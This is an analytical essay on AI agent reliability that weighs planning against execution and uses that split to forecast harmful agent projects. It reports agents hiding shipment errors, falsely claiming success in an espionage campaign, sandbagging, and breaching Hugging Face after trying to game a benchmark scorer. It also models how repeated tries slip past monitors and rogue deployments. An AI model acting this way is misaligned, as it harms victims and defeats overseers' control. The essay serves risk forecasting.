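Notes help only if the agent writes down what it will need and reads it at the right time. The person who tried Vending-Bench noted suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day, including whether the day had been good, but never reread the summaries, though writing them may still have helped it reason. GPT-4o mini used its memory tools about as often with all three memory sizes, so it didn't compensate for a smaller memory by taking more notes.

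According to Digitalic, an experimental feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and look up requirements, failed attempts and test results in earlier messages. Notes can also preserve bad decisions. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.7 wrote down a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

Summaries work best when the agent needs only a little information to continue. MAKER could discard its whole history after every move because the position of the disks contained everything it needed. The web agent that Erdogan and colleagues tested similarly wrote a new plan after every action, and each plan carried forward the facts the agent had just discovered.

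A checkpoint is a saved state that the agent can return to after a mistake. Oota and colleagues tested a search executor that uses a simple form of checkpointing by restarting the environment before each attempt. But the extra attempts explained only a small part of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's large gain on household tasks.

Checkpoints depend on noticing errors in time. If the agent saves its state after creating an empty backup file, going back to that checkpoint restores the empty file.

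### What repeated runs show about planning

If an agent completes a task in some runs and fails it in others, it can plan that task adequately at least some of the time, unless it succeeded by guessing or cheating. The failed runs could still have had worse plans, since many agents write a new plan for each run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Its twelve metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well an agent can predict its own failures, and safety.

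One way to measure whether an agent gets the same outcome each time is to take its success rate p on each task, calculate (2p − 1)² and average the results. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest therefore scores 1, while one that solves every task in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The metric distinguishes the first agent, which resembles a weak planner, from the second, which resembles an unreliable executor, even though both have an accuracy of 80%.

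All 15 models had low outcome consistency. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, but that doesn't necessarily make them more useful, because a model that fails the same tasks every time also gets a high consistency score.

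Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in different orders. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents need more stable planning and execution. A different order isn't always worse, though, since an agent can often look up two facts in either order.

The same experiments suggest that agents now recover well from errors they can see. When the researchers made tools and connections fail at random 20% of the time, most models did almost as well as before. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still reduced many models' accuracy. These experiments mainly tested whether agents could retry or work around a fault, whereas Vending-Bench's early breakdowns began when agents misunderstood the cause of a visible error.

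Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark and turned off the usual randomness in word choice where the model allowed it. Results from one kind of task may not carry over to another. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* warns that an agent can be reliable on open-ended reasoning but struggle with customer service, or the reverse.

### 53,100 runs of everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) repeated runs on a much larger scale, testing 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or an appointment from a folder of messy and conflicting files. Each model had three attempts at each of three levels of reasoning effort. The tasks are short for an agent, with a median run of about one to three minutes depending on the harness, so they test consistency rather than endurance.

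| | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| If every task had a 62.5% chance | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |
| Average of all models and harnesses | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| If every task had a 44.4% chance | 44.4% | 82.8% | 8.8% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best model, succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half the tasks. It failed all three on 24.9% and had mixed results on 26.3%. Mixed results would have been much more common if every task had carried the same risk of failure, so success depended heavily on the task.

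At least a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures in these figures can't be due to a lasting inability to plan. The model failed 37.5% of its attempts. Tasks that it failed all three times account for 24.9 percentage points of that, and the other 12.6 points come from tasks that it completed in another attempt with the same harness and effort. More attempts per task would probably raise the one-third figure. The remaining failures could come from a missing plan, missing knowledge or a step that the model gets wrong every time.

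Agents sometimes did the main job correctly but ignored part of the request. In one task, they had to choose a restaurant that all the guests could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that determined the budget and timing. They chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. In 331 attempts, they failed solely because the agent didn't name the required files. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts with the Codex harness but in only one of nine with OpenClaw. The harness can therefore affect whether a model follows an instruction, even though the average success rates of the five harnesses differed by less than three percentage points.

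Some of the inconsistency also comes from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 answers repeatedly, six got a pass at least once and a fail at least once. Human reviewers checked a sample of its verdicts on single criteria and agreed with 186 of 198 passes and 64 of 80 fails.

On other tasks, failures may be more predictable. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs, and about 60% under the most generous scoring. If that scoring counts a task as solved after one success, GPT-5.5 failed most of the remaining 48% in all five runs, so extra attempts would add little.

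### Research and software projects

Deciding what to do can be harder in a real project than in a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

If an agent can complete the engineering, unreliable execution is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The agent may instead struggle to judge which experiments would answer the question and when the evidence is strong enough, a skill closer to planning than to execution. This would fit METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. But researchers can also reject a well-designed study because of a mistake in the analysis, and two cases are too few to show which problem is more common.

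In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, under Jarred Sumner's supervision. This long software project shows what agents can do when a person provides more of the direction. A port requires less planning than research does, because the existing program already shows what the new one should do. Developers can also compare the two programs to find errors.

In figures OpenAI published in September 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully involved human intervention. Its November update put the success rate for tasks of that length at 35%. If the same share of those successes involved intervention, agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks without help. People might have intervened to correct the plan, fix an execution error or supply missing information, and the intervention rate alone doesn't show which kind of help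 agents needed most.

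## Security tests and real incidents with multi-step attacks

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes a campaign that the company detected that September. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the coding agent Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases.

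### Human plans and machine execution

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each operation. With those few decisions, the operators still did most of the high-level planning. They chose the targets and built the harness. They also approved the move from gathering information to attacking, the use of stolen logins, and the choice of which data to take. Claude worked out many of the smaller steps within each stage.

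Claude's reported errors were mostly false claims of success. It overstated its findings, claimed to have logins that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as secret. Like the empty backup file in the database migration, a false claim produces no error message, so the operators had to check Claude's results and thus provided part of the error recovery as well as the plan. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

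The operators made the main decisions, so the campaign doesn't show that Claude would have planned badly. The low number of successes is also hard to interpret, since some targets may have had good defences. Anthropic made the estimate of 80% to 90% itself and doesn't explain how it measured the work.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs simulated attacks in which the agent has to find its own route. One simulation, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take full control of a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The testers only give the agent access to the network and tell it to attack. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

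The first two rows below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), and the others come from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | no |
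| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | | no |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. A model that finishes three of ten could have a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and one that finishes six could have a rate between 26% and 88%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI's first published figure for GPT-5.5 was two of ten.

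Small differences in reliability per step could explain the large differences in these results. If the risk of failure is the same at every step and a model can't recover from errors, it needs 96.3% accuracy per step to finish 30% of attempts and 98.4% to finish 60%. The models were much closer together on short tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed just over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, in the same range as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But a model that plans better could also score about the same as others on short tasks and higher on long ones.

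If three of Claude Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. They would have averaged about 12 if the risk of failure were the same at every step. The difference may be because later steps were harder or because the agent repaired some early errors, but seven attempts are too few to tell. AISI does not explain in either of its posts what stopped the agent in The Last Ones.

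AISI reports that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the Cooling Tower simulation, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished this seven-step attack only half as often as the 32-step one. If every step in an attack carried the same risk of failure, that risk would have to be about ten times higher in Cooling Tower than in the 32-step attack to produce this result. A few hard steps can therefore matter more than many easier ones, as they did for o4-mini in Checker Jumping.

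#### What larger budgets change

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. The average number of completed steps was still rising at that limit, and AISI expects more tokens to raise it further. Recent models benefit the most from larger budgets. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, they also get further with the same number of tokens, so longer attempts alone don't explain their lead.

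The steady rise suggests that some attempts stopped only because the tokens ran out, since a larger budget wouldn't help an agent that had run out of ideas or destroyed its only route. Agents could spend the extra tokens on recovery or replanning, and AISI's averages don't separate the two.

AISI's collection of separate security tasks includes six that would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. Yet it finished only three of ten attempts at the 20-hour network attack, even with a much larger token budget. If that attack were just two or three long tasks in a row, GPT-5.5 should have finished nearly every time. The difficulty may lie in combining the parts, which requires choosing where to go next and remembering what earlier steps uncovered. AISI says its attack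 simulations require both sustained planning and execution. Giving some of the agents a plan would help show which one limits them.

Recovering from mistakes is also unusually easy on the simulated networks, because they have no active defenders and AISI doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. A failed action only uses up tokens. Suppose that, on a real network, each failed action had a 2% chance of alerting someone who would shut the agent out. An agent that needed 50 failed actions to find a working attack would have only a 36% chance of avoiding being shut out first. AISI concludes that Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but doesn't conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

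### How a request for help became an attack

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a given program through a specific weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack on Hugging Face from about 1,300 trajectories and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's timeline shows no initial plan to attack Hugging Face.

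The incident began on the evening of July 8, when an agent whose task was impossible concluded that the weakness in its task could never lead to the flag and left a message asking for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting messages. Many of them also had impossible tasks, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

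The next morning, the first agent passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent began organising work on ways to fool the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed. It compared several approaches, assigned them to other agents and appointed recruiters to find agents for risky experiments, specifically ones with little budget left. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it.

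This was planning on a large scale, but the idea of targeting Hugging Face came from the first agent, which had noticed a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anyone had a login. A different agent found working logins on July 10 and got data out of one of Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. Another agent repeated the result and posted it. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon, an agent gained deeper access and started coordinating the others, and they split the work. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board eventually joined.

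The later stages of the attack were therefore planned, but the planning began only after the attack was under way. Each earlier step made sense to the agent that took it, because that agent was responding to what another agent had just posted.

METR had language models classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
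|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, but if they are right, three-quarters of these agents joined for reasons that didn't include an assignment. METR also found that agents often joined in the hope of finding something interesting, without a clear idea of how the attack would help them.

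#### The same attack seen from outside

The attack looked more deliberate to Hugging Face, its victim. After reconstructing about 17,600 actions, the company described a single agent that guessed the site might hold the benchmark's solutions and set out to steal them. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes this summary. By contrast, METR estimates that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents it classified, and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%.

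METR was in a better position to judge, because it could read the agents' reasoning while Hugging Face saw only their actions. But the two motives overlap, and METR found them hard to tell apart. Hugging Face's description also includes much trial and error. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do.

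### A false belief about the scorer

The agents didn't need to attack anyone to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and METR believes submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score. They chose not to because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version didn't check this. According to OpenAI, none of the agents' work improved their scores.

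This was a failure of plan formation caused by a false belief. Even perfect execution couldn't have raised the score of an agent that already had the right flag. The mistake was also hard to discover because the scorer ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and by then it could no longer observe anything. Agents tried to get around this by having other agents send back information after submitting. In the period METR studied, the agents learned part of the command that started the scorer but not that their belief was wrong.

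The agents were better at correcting beliefs they could test. The newer organising agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs that agents had to break into, though it thought this unlikely. It assigned other agents to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none.

Execution was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Another kept filling a queue that other agents needed and ignored their requests to pause. But coordination sometimes helped the agents recover. When a file that a team depended on disappeared and the agent in charge of it didn't respond, another agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown and restored the file.

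Such errors did less damage to the group than they would have done to a lone agent. If 500 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding the next step, at least one would find it 99% of the time, and it could post the result for everyone else. The real agents weren't independent, because most ran the same model and read the same messages. Still, one agent's failure rarely ended the project, so the simple formula for compounding errors doesn't apply to the group. METR thinks the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It also says some of the coordination may have distracted them from their goals.

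Forgetting explains little of the agents' willingness to go beyond their tasks. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, although a few refused. In one case, however, an agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says the first agent had forgotten its qualms, which would make this a memory failure like the lost instruction about the payments tables.

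The attack ended when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, not because errors accumulated. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, had already stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on July 12. METR thinks an outside process shut them down. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that by the time of the lockout, the agents had obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

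### Who investigated, and what went unnoticed

METR investigated independently, but within limits that OpenAI set. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. A later break-in to OpenAI's own systems fell outside those dates. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

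The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The order of events is more certain than the descriptions of skilful organisation, because the investigators could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote them.

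Earlier activity attracted much less scrutiny. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message between agents was a note left on May 12 asking for a missing file. An OpenAI team noticed similar messages around the end of May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The full investigation came only after agents had broken into another company. Attacks that fail after a few steps are unlikely to be investigated this way, and some may never be noticed, so the known incidents don't give a failure rate for either planning or execution.

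## What the distinction implies for forecasts of harmful projects

Suppose an agent keeps failing at a harmful project of 500 steps. A forecast of when it will succeed depends on why it fails.

If an agent fails at a harmful project because it can't identify which steps would work, more careful execution won't help much, and neither will a harness that keeps better notes. Further attempts help only if the agent sometimes writes a better plan. The agent becomes dangerous on its own once models get better at planning, but a person who gives it a sound plan removes the obstacle immediately.

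If execution is what limits the agent, small improvements can quickly make a harmful project feasible. Halving the rate of errors that the agent fails to repair roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete, according to the horizon formula. A better model could halve that rate, but so could a harness that checks results or a memory that loses less information.

| Unrepaired errors | Chance of finishing 500 steps | Failed attempts that get past halfway, per success |
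|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 steps | 0.7% | 11 |
| 1 in 200 steps | 8% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 400 steps | 29% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 800 steps | 54% | 0.4 |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. If unrepaired errors halved at the same pace, this agent would go from almost certain failure to better than even odds of success in 21 months.

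An agent that fails in execution should also give some warning, because it often gets far before it fails. The last column shows that these near misses greatly outnumber successes at first, but not for long. They are useful as warnings only if someone recognises them. For example, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. An agent without a workable plan might never get far enough to leave such signs, so a sudden advance in planning could be more surprising.

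Few real agents will fit either forecast exactly. When Erdogan and colleagues varied the planner and the executor on the same tasks, a good plan partly made up for a poor executor.

### Who supplies the plan

Poor planning by agents gives little protection against people who already know what to do. The operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, for example, mainly needed Claude to carry out the work. A novice would also need the agent to plan, so better planning would help novices most, while better execution would help experts too.

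A person can also make up for poor execution. Suppose someone checks the 500-step project every 50 steps and has the agent repeat any stage that went wrong. If the agent makes one unrepaired error per 100 steps on average, it completes a stage about 61% of the time, so the ten stages take about 17 tries in total. The project is then almost certain to succeed, whereas the agent alone would finish it less than 1% of the time. This works only if the person can recognise a failed stage and the agent can safely repeat it.

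When an AI system starts a harmful project itself, nobody supplies the plan or checks the work, so the system must be able to both plan and execute the project. It must also hide what it is doing from the people who run it, and have some tendency to use its abilities this way. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it can do damage.

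An agent inside an AI company may start with an advantage, because it already has access that an outside attacker would have to gain. According to the law firm Akerman's summary of a METR assessment, none of the four developers studied had strict, universal limits on what agents could do. In a related METR survey, about 40% of people working with advanced agents let them run commands without restriction for low-stakes work.

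An AI system can carry out a harmful project without a complete plan at the start. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a request for help, and agents planned the later stages as they went. A forecaster who waits for evidence that an agent can write a long harmful plan in advance could miss a project that develops this way.

### Repeated attempts and the risk of being caught

Even an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9^20), assuming nobody stops it after a failure.

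Suppose each of an agent's tries succeeds with probability s, and after each failed try, defenders catch and permanently stop the agent with probability d. Let P be the agent's chance of ever succeeding. It succeeds on the first try with probability s. With probability (1 − s)(1 − d), it fails but isn't caught, and its chance of ever succeeding is again P. So P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P, which gives P = s/(s + (1 − s)d).

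| Success per try | Only one try | Defenders stop 20% of failed tries | Defenders stop 2% of failed tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 98% |

For harmful projects, detection matters as much as ability. If an agent succeeds on 1% of tries and can keep trying until it is caught, cutting the chance of detection per try from 20% to 2% helps it about as much as raising its success rate per try to 9%.

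The last two columns assume unlimited tries. With at most 20, the 85% falls to 78%. The formula also keeps s and d fixed, but defenders who notice a failed attack may repair the weakness or watch more closely. An attacker with many targets, however, can lose access to one and continue with the next. Noticing an attempt also doesn't by itself count towards d. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board and let the run continue.

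Some projects allow only one attempt, because failure exposes the project or uses up the opportunity. An AI system that tries to lock out its supervisors, for example, may not get a second chance. In that case d is 1, and the chance of success is s. An agent that waits until it is very likely to succeed would need a long time horizon at 95% or 99% success, not just at 50%. But an agent that misjudges its chances might try much earlier, and its failure would then be a warning.

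The 88% figure also depends on the tries being independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every try rests on the same false belief and can't succeed, and that otherwise each try has a 20% chance of success. The average is still 10% per try, but 20 tries now give only a 49% chance of at least one success. Agents that run the same model are especially likely to share a flaw. Bengio and colleagues warn about such correlated failures, although they found little evidence of them in deployed systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a later example, since they shared a false belief about how the scorer worked.

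Repeated runs on long software tasks suggest that retrying can help a lot, but only on some tasks. Cotra reports that METR had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Someone who could retry and recognise a correct result could therefore complete ten more tasks than someone who needed the agent to succeed every time. The agent never solved the other five, and a new plan or supplying missing knowledge might have helped more there than another attempt.

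### Missing feedback and active opponents

These forecasts rely on benchmarks, but harmful projects may be harder than benchmark tasks. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. METR scores every task automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended judgment. No task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals may change during a project and people may disagree about whether it was done well. An attacker may get even less feedback, since defenders who have noticed an intruder may not reveal it.

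METR's tests suggest that the distinction between planning and execution matters for forecasts of harmful projects. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. In one such benchmark, MirrorCode, the agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse when they needed strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of how an adversary would react.

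But some harmful projects do provide clear feedback. An agent that tries a stolen login learns whether it works, and METR found that agents are good at finding security weaknesses. Staying hidden for months provides less clear feedback. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* argues that time horizons can vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. A forecaster should therefore estimate each part of a project separately, because an agent that breaks in easily may still be unable to stay hidden.

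Opponents can also make a good plan obsolete, so an agent that faces them needs to replan as well as recover from its own errors. If they can read its reasoning, they may discover the plan before it acts. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

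That protection depends on someone monitoring the model. People can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers, where the developer can't see its reasoning.

### Abilities that improve together

If the same training improves both planning and execution, distinguishing between them may not help much to predict when agents could carry out harmful projects. Thinking models did better than earlier ones at keeping a running sum and at solving formal planning problems. If the two abilities keep rising together, a forecaster could simply extend the overall trend.

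That trend may have become steeper. In November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which The Indian Express covers in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the finding covers tasks that are easy to measure, and that METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3. The public version also lacks most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's contribution, because Anthropic removed it.

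Some forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems might be less than a year from developing their successors without people. But an overall score can't show how much of the improvement came from planning, and faster gains on measurable tasks don't necessarily mean equally fast gains in judgment or stealth.

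Even if planning and execution improve together, the distinction helps predict what people can do with an existing model. Without training it further, they can write it a plan, put it in a better harness or run it a hundred times. How much each of these helps depends on whether the model fails at planning or execution.

### Failure by choice

An agent may also fail because it refuses or deliberately does badly, and a deliberately bad plan could look exactly like an inability to plan. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one test, OpenAI's o3 considered in its written reasoning whether to sabotage its answers so that it would be deployed.

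Testers can reduce this problem by using harmless tasks that require the same skills, training the model not to refuse, and reading its reasoning for signs that it is holding back. None of these methods is certain to work, and they are less reliable if the model recognises the test. A forecast of misuse should also allow for people removing a model's safeguards, since a refusal does not show what the model could do without them.

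An agent's willingness to break rules can also make it look more capable than it is. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or went beyond their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. They had cheated in some of the long-task runs that appeared successful. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. Breaking rules to pass a test is therefore only weak evidence that an agent would start a long project of its own.

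### What official assessments say

Official assessments mostly treat planning and execution as a single ability. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say that an AI system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures to cause a loss of control. They conclude that current systems can't do this, citing evidence that agents fail on longer tasks, lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Losing track is an execution failure, while adapting may require recovery or replanning. This evidence supports the claim that agents can't complete long projects, but not the claim that they can't form long-term plans.

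The *International AI Safety Report* covers evidence only up to December 2025, and some of it is now dated. It describes agents as reliable on some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. A few months later, METR estimated an 80% time horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* covers the same assessment, but Claude Mythos Preview has since completed most of its attempts at AISI's 32-step attack, which had no active defenders.

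*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) also describes current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but it cites the *International AI Safety Report* for that judgment, so it isn't independent confirmation. It recommends tracking more specific abilities that could emerge before then, such as copying oneself to other computers and resisting shutdown. Tracking them would help identify single steps that block an otherwise workable project. For instance, Bengio and colleagues say that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

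METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running inside an AI company without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make one highly robust. They couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

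This conclusion is consistent with both poor planning and poor execution. Starting a small deployment takes fewer steps than keeping one running, so it leaves fewer chances for execution errors. Keeping it running also requires the agents to predict what investigators will do, which is closer to planning. According to Akerman's summary, agents had weaker judgment and were less reliable than people, and they failed badly at open-ended work.

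The assessment also depended on the cooperation of the companies, which could withdraw without any public notice. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. Its later review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment was based on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they relied solely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

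### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, thinks forecasters make too much of METR's time horizons. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He points out that METR's tasks left plenty of room for improvement if one required 80% or 95% success. He also doubts the trend will continue, because exponential growth usually runs into limits, and says much of the recent progress probably came from tools and harnesses rather than larger models.

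Marcus's earlier article *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* cited a test by Penrose in which AI models tracked account balances using a year of real business data. The models' errors tended to compound over time. The test is now old, but its result resembles that of the running-sum experiment.

Marcus is right that a 50% success rate is far too low for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. But that rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, as long as failed attempts use few resources and rarely lead to detection. His criticism applies better to projects that allow only one attempt.

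His emphasis on reliability is also less reassuring than it sounds. If poor execution is what limits agents, fairly small improvements could make much longer projects possible. And if tools and harnesses produced much of the recent progress, people may be able to improve agents considerably without waiting for a better model. His doubts about whether agents can handle open-ended tasks and model the world accurately are a stronger reason to expect slow progress, because better error checking wouldn't necessarily fix those weaknesses.

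### What a forecaster should ask for

A forecaster should ask developers and evaluators for more than a single success rate:

- Success with the agent's own plan and with a supplied plan, on the same tasks and with both a weak and a strong executor. If a supplied plan helps a great deal, an expert could already achieve much more with the agent than its ordinary score suggests.
- The recovery rate after planted errors, with silent errors reported separately. This needs a large sample. If an agent repairs 45 of 50 planted errors, its true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%, and its horizon would be more than six times longer at the top of that range than at the bottom.
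- Success over repeated runs, including how many tasks the agent solves every time, sometimes and never. Ten runs of an attack are too few to rule out a serious risk. An agent with a 10% chance per try would fail all ten about 35% of the time.
- Time horizons at 80% success and above, for projects that allow only one attempt.
- The share of failed attempts that active defenders notice and stop, and how far the agent gets first. Without this figure, nobody can tell how much repeated attempts would help.
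- How often people intervened, and whether they supplied a plan, corrected an error or merely gave permission to continue.
- The effect of a better harness, more memory or a larger token budget on the same model.
- Results for models that companies use internally, as well as those they have released. Rodriguez reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic included three internal models that were better than any available to the public, so a forecast based on public models could already be out of date.
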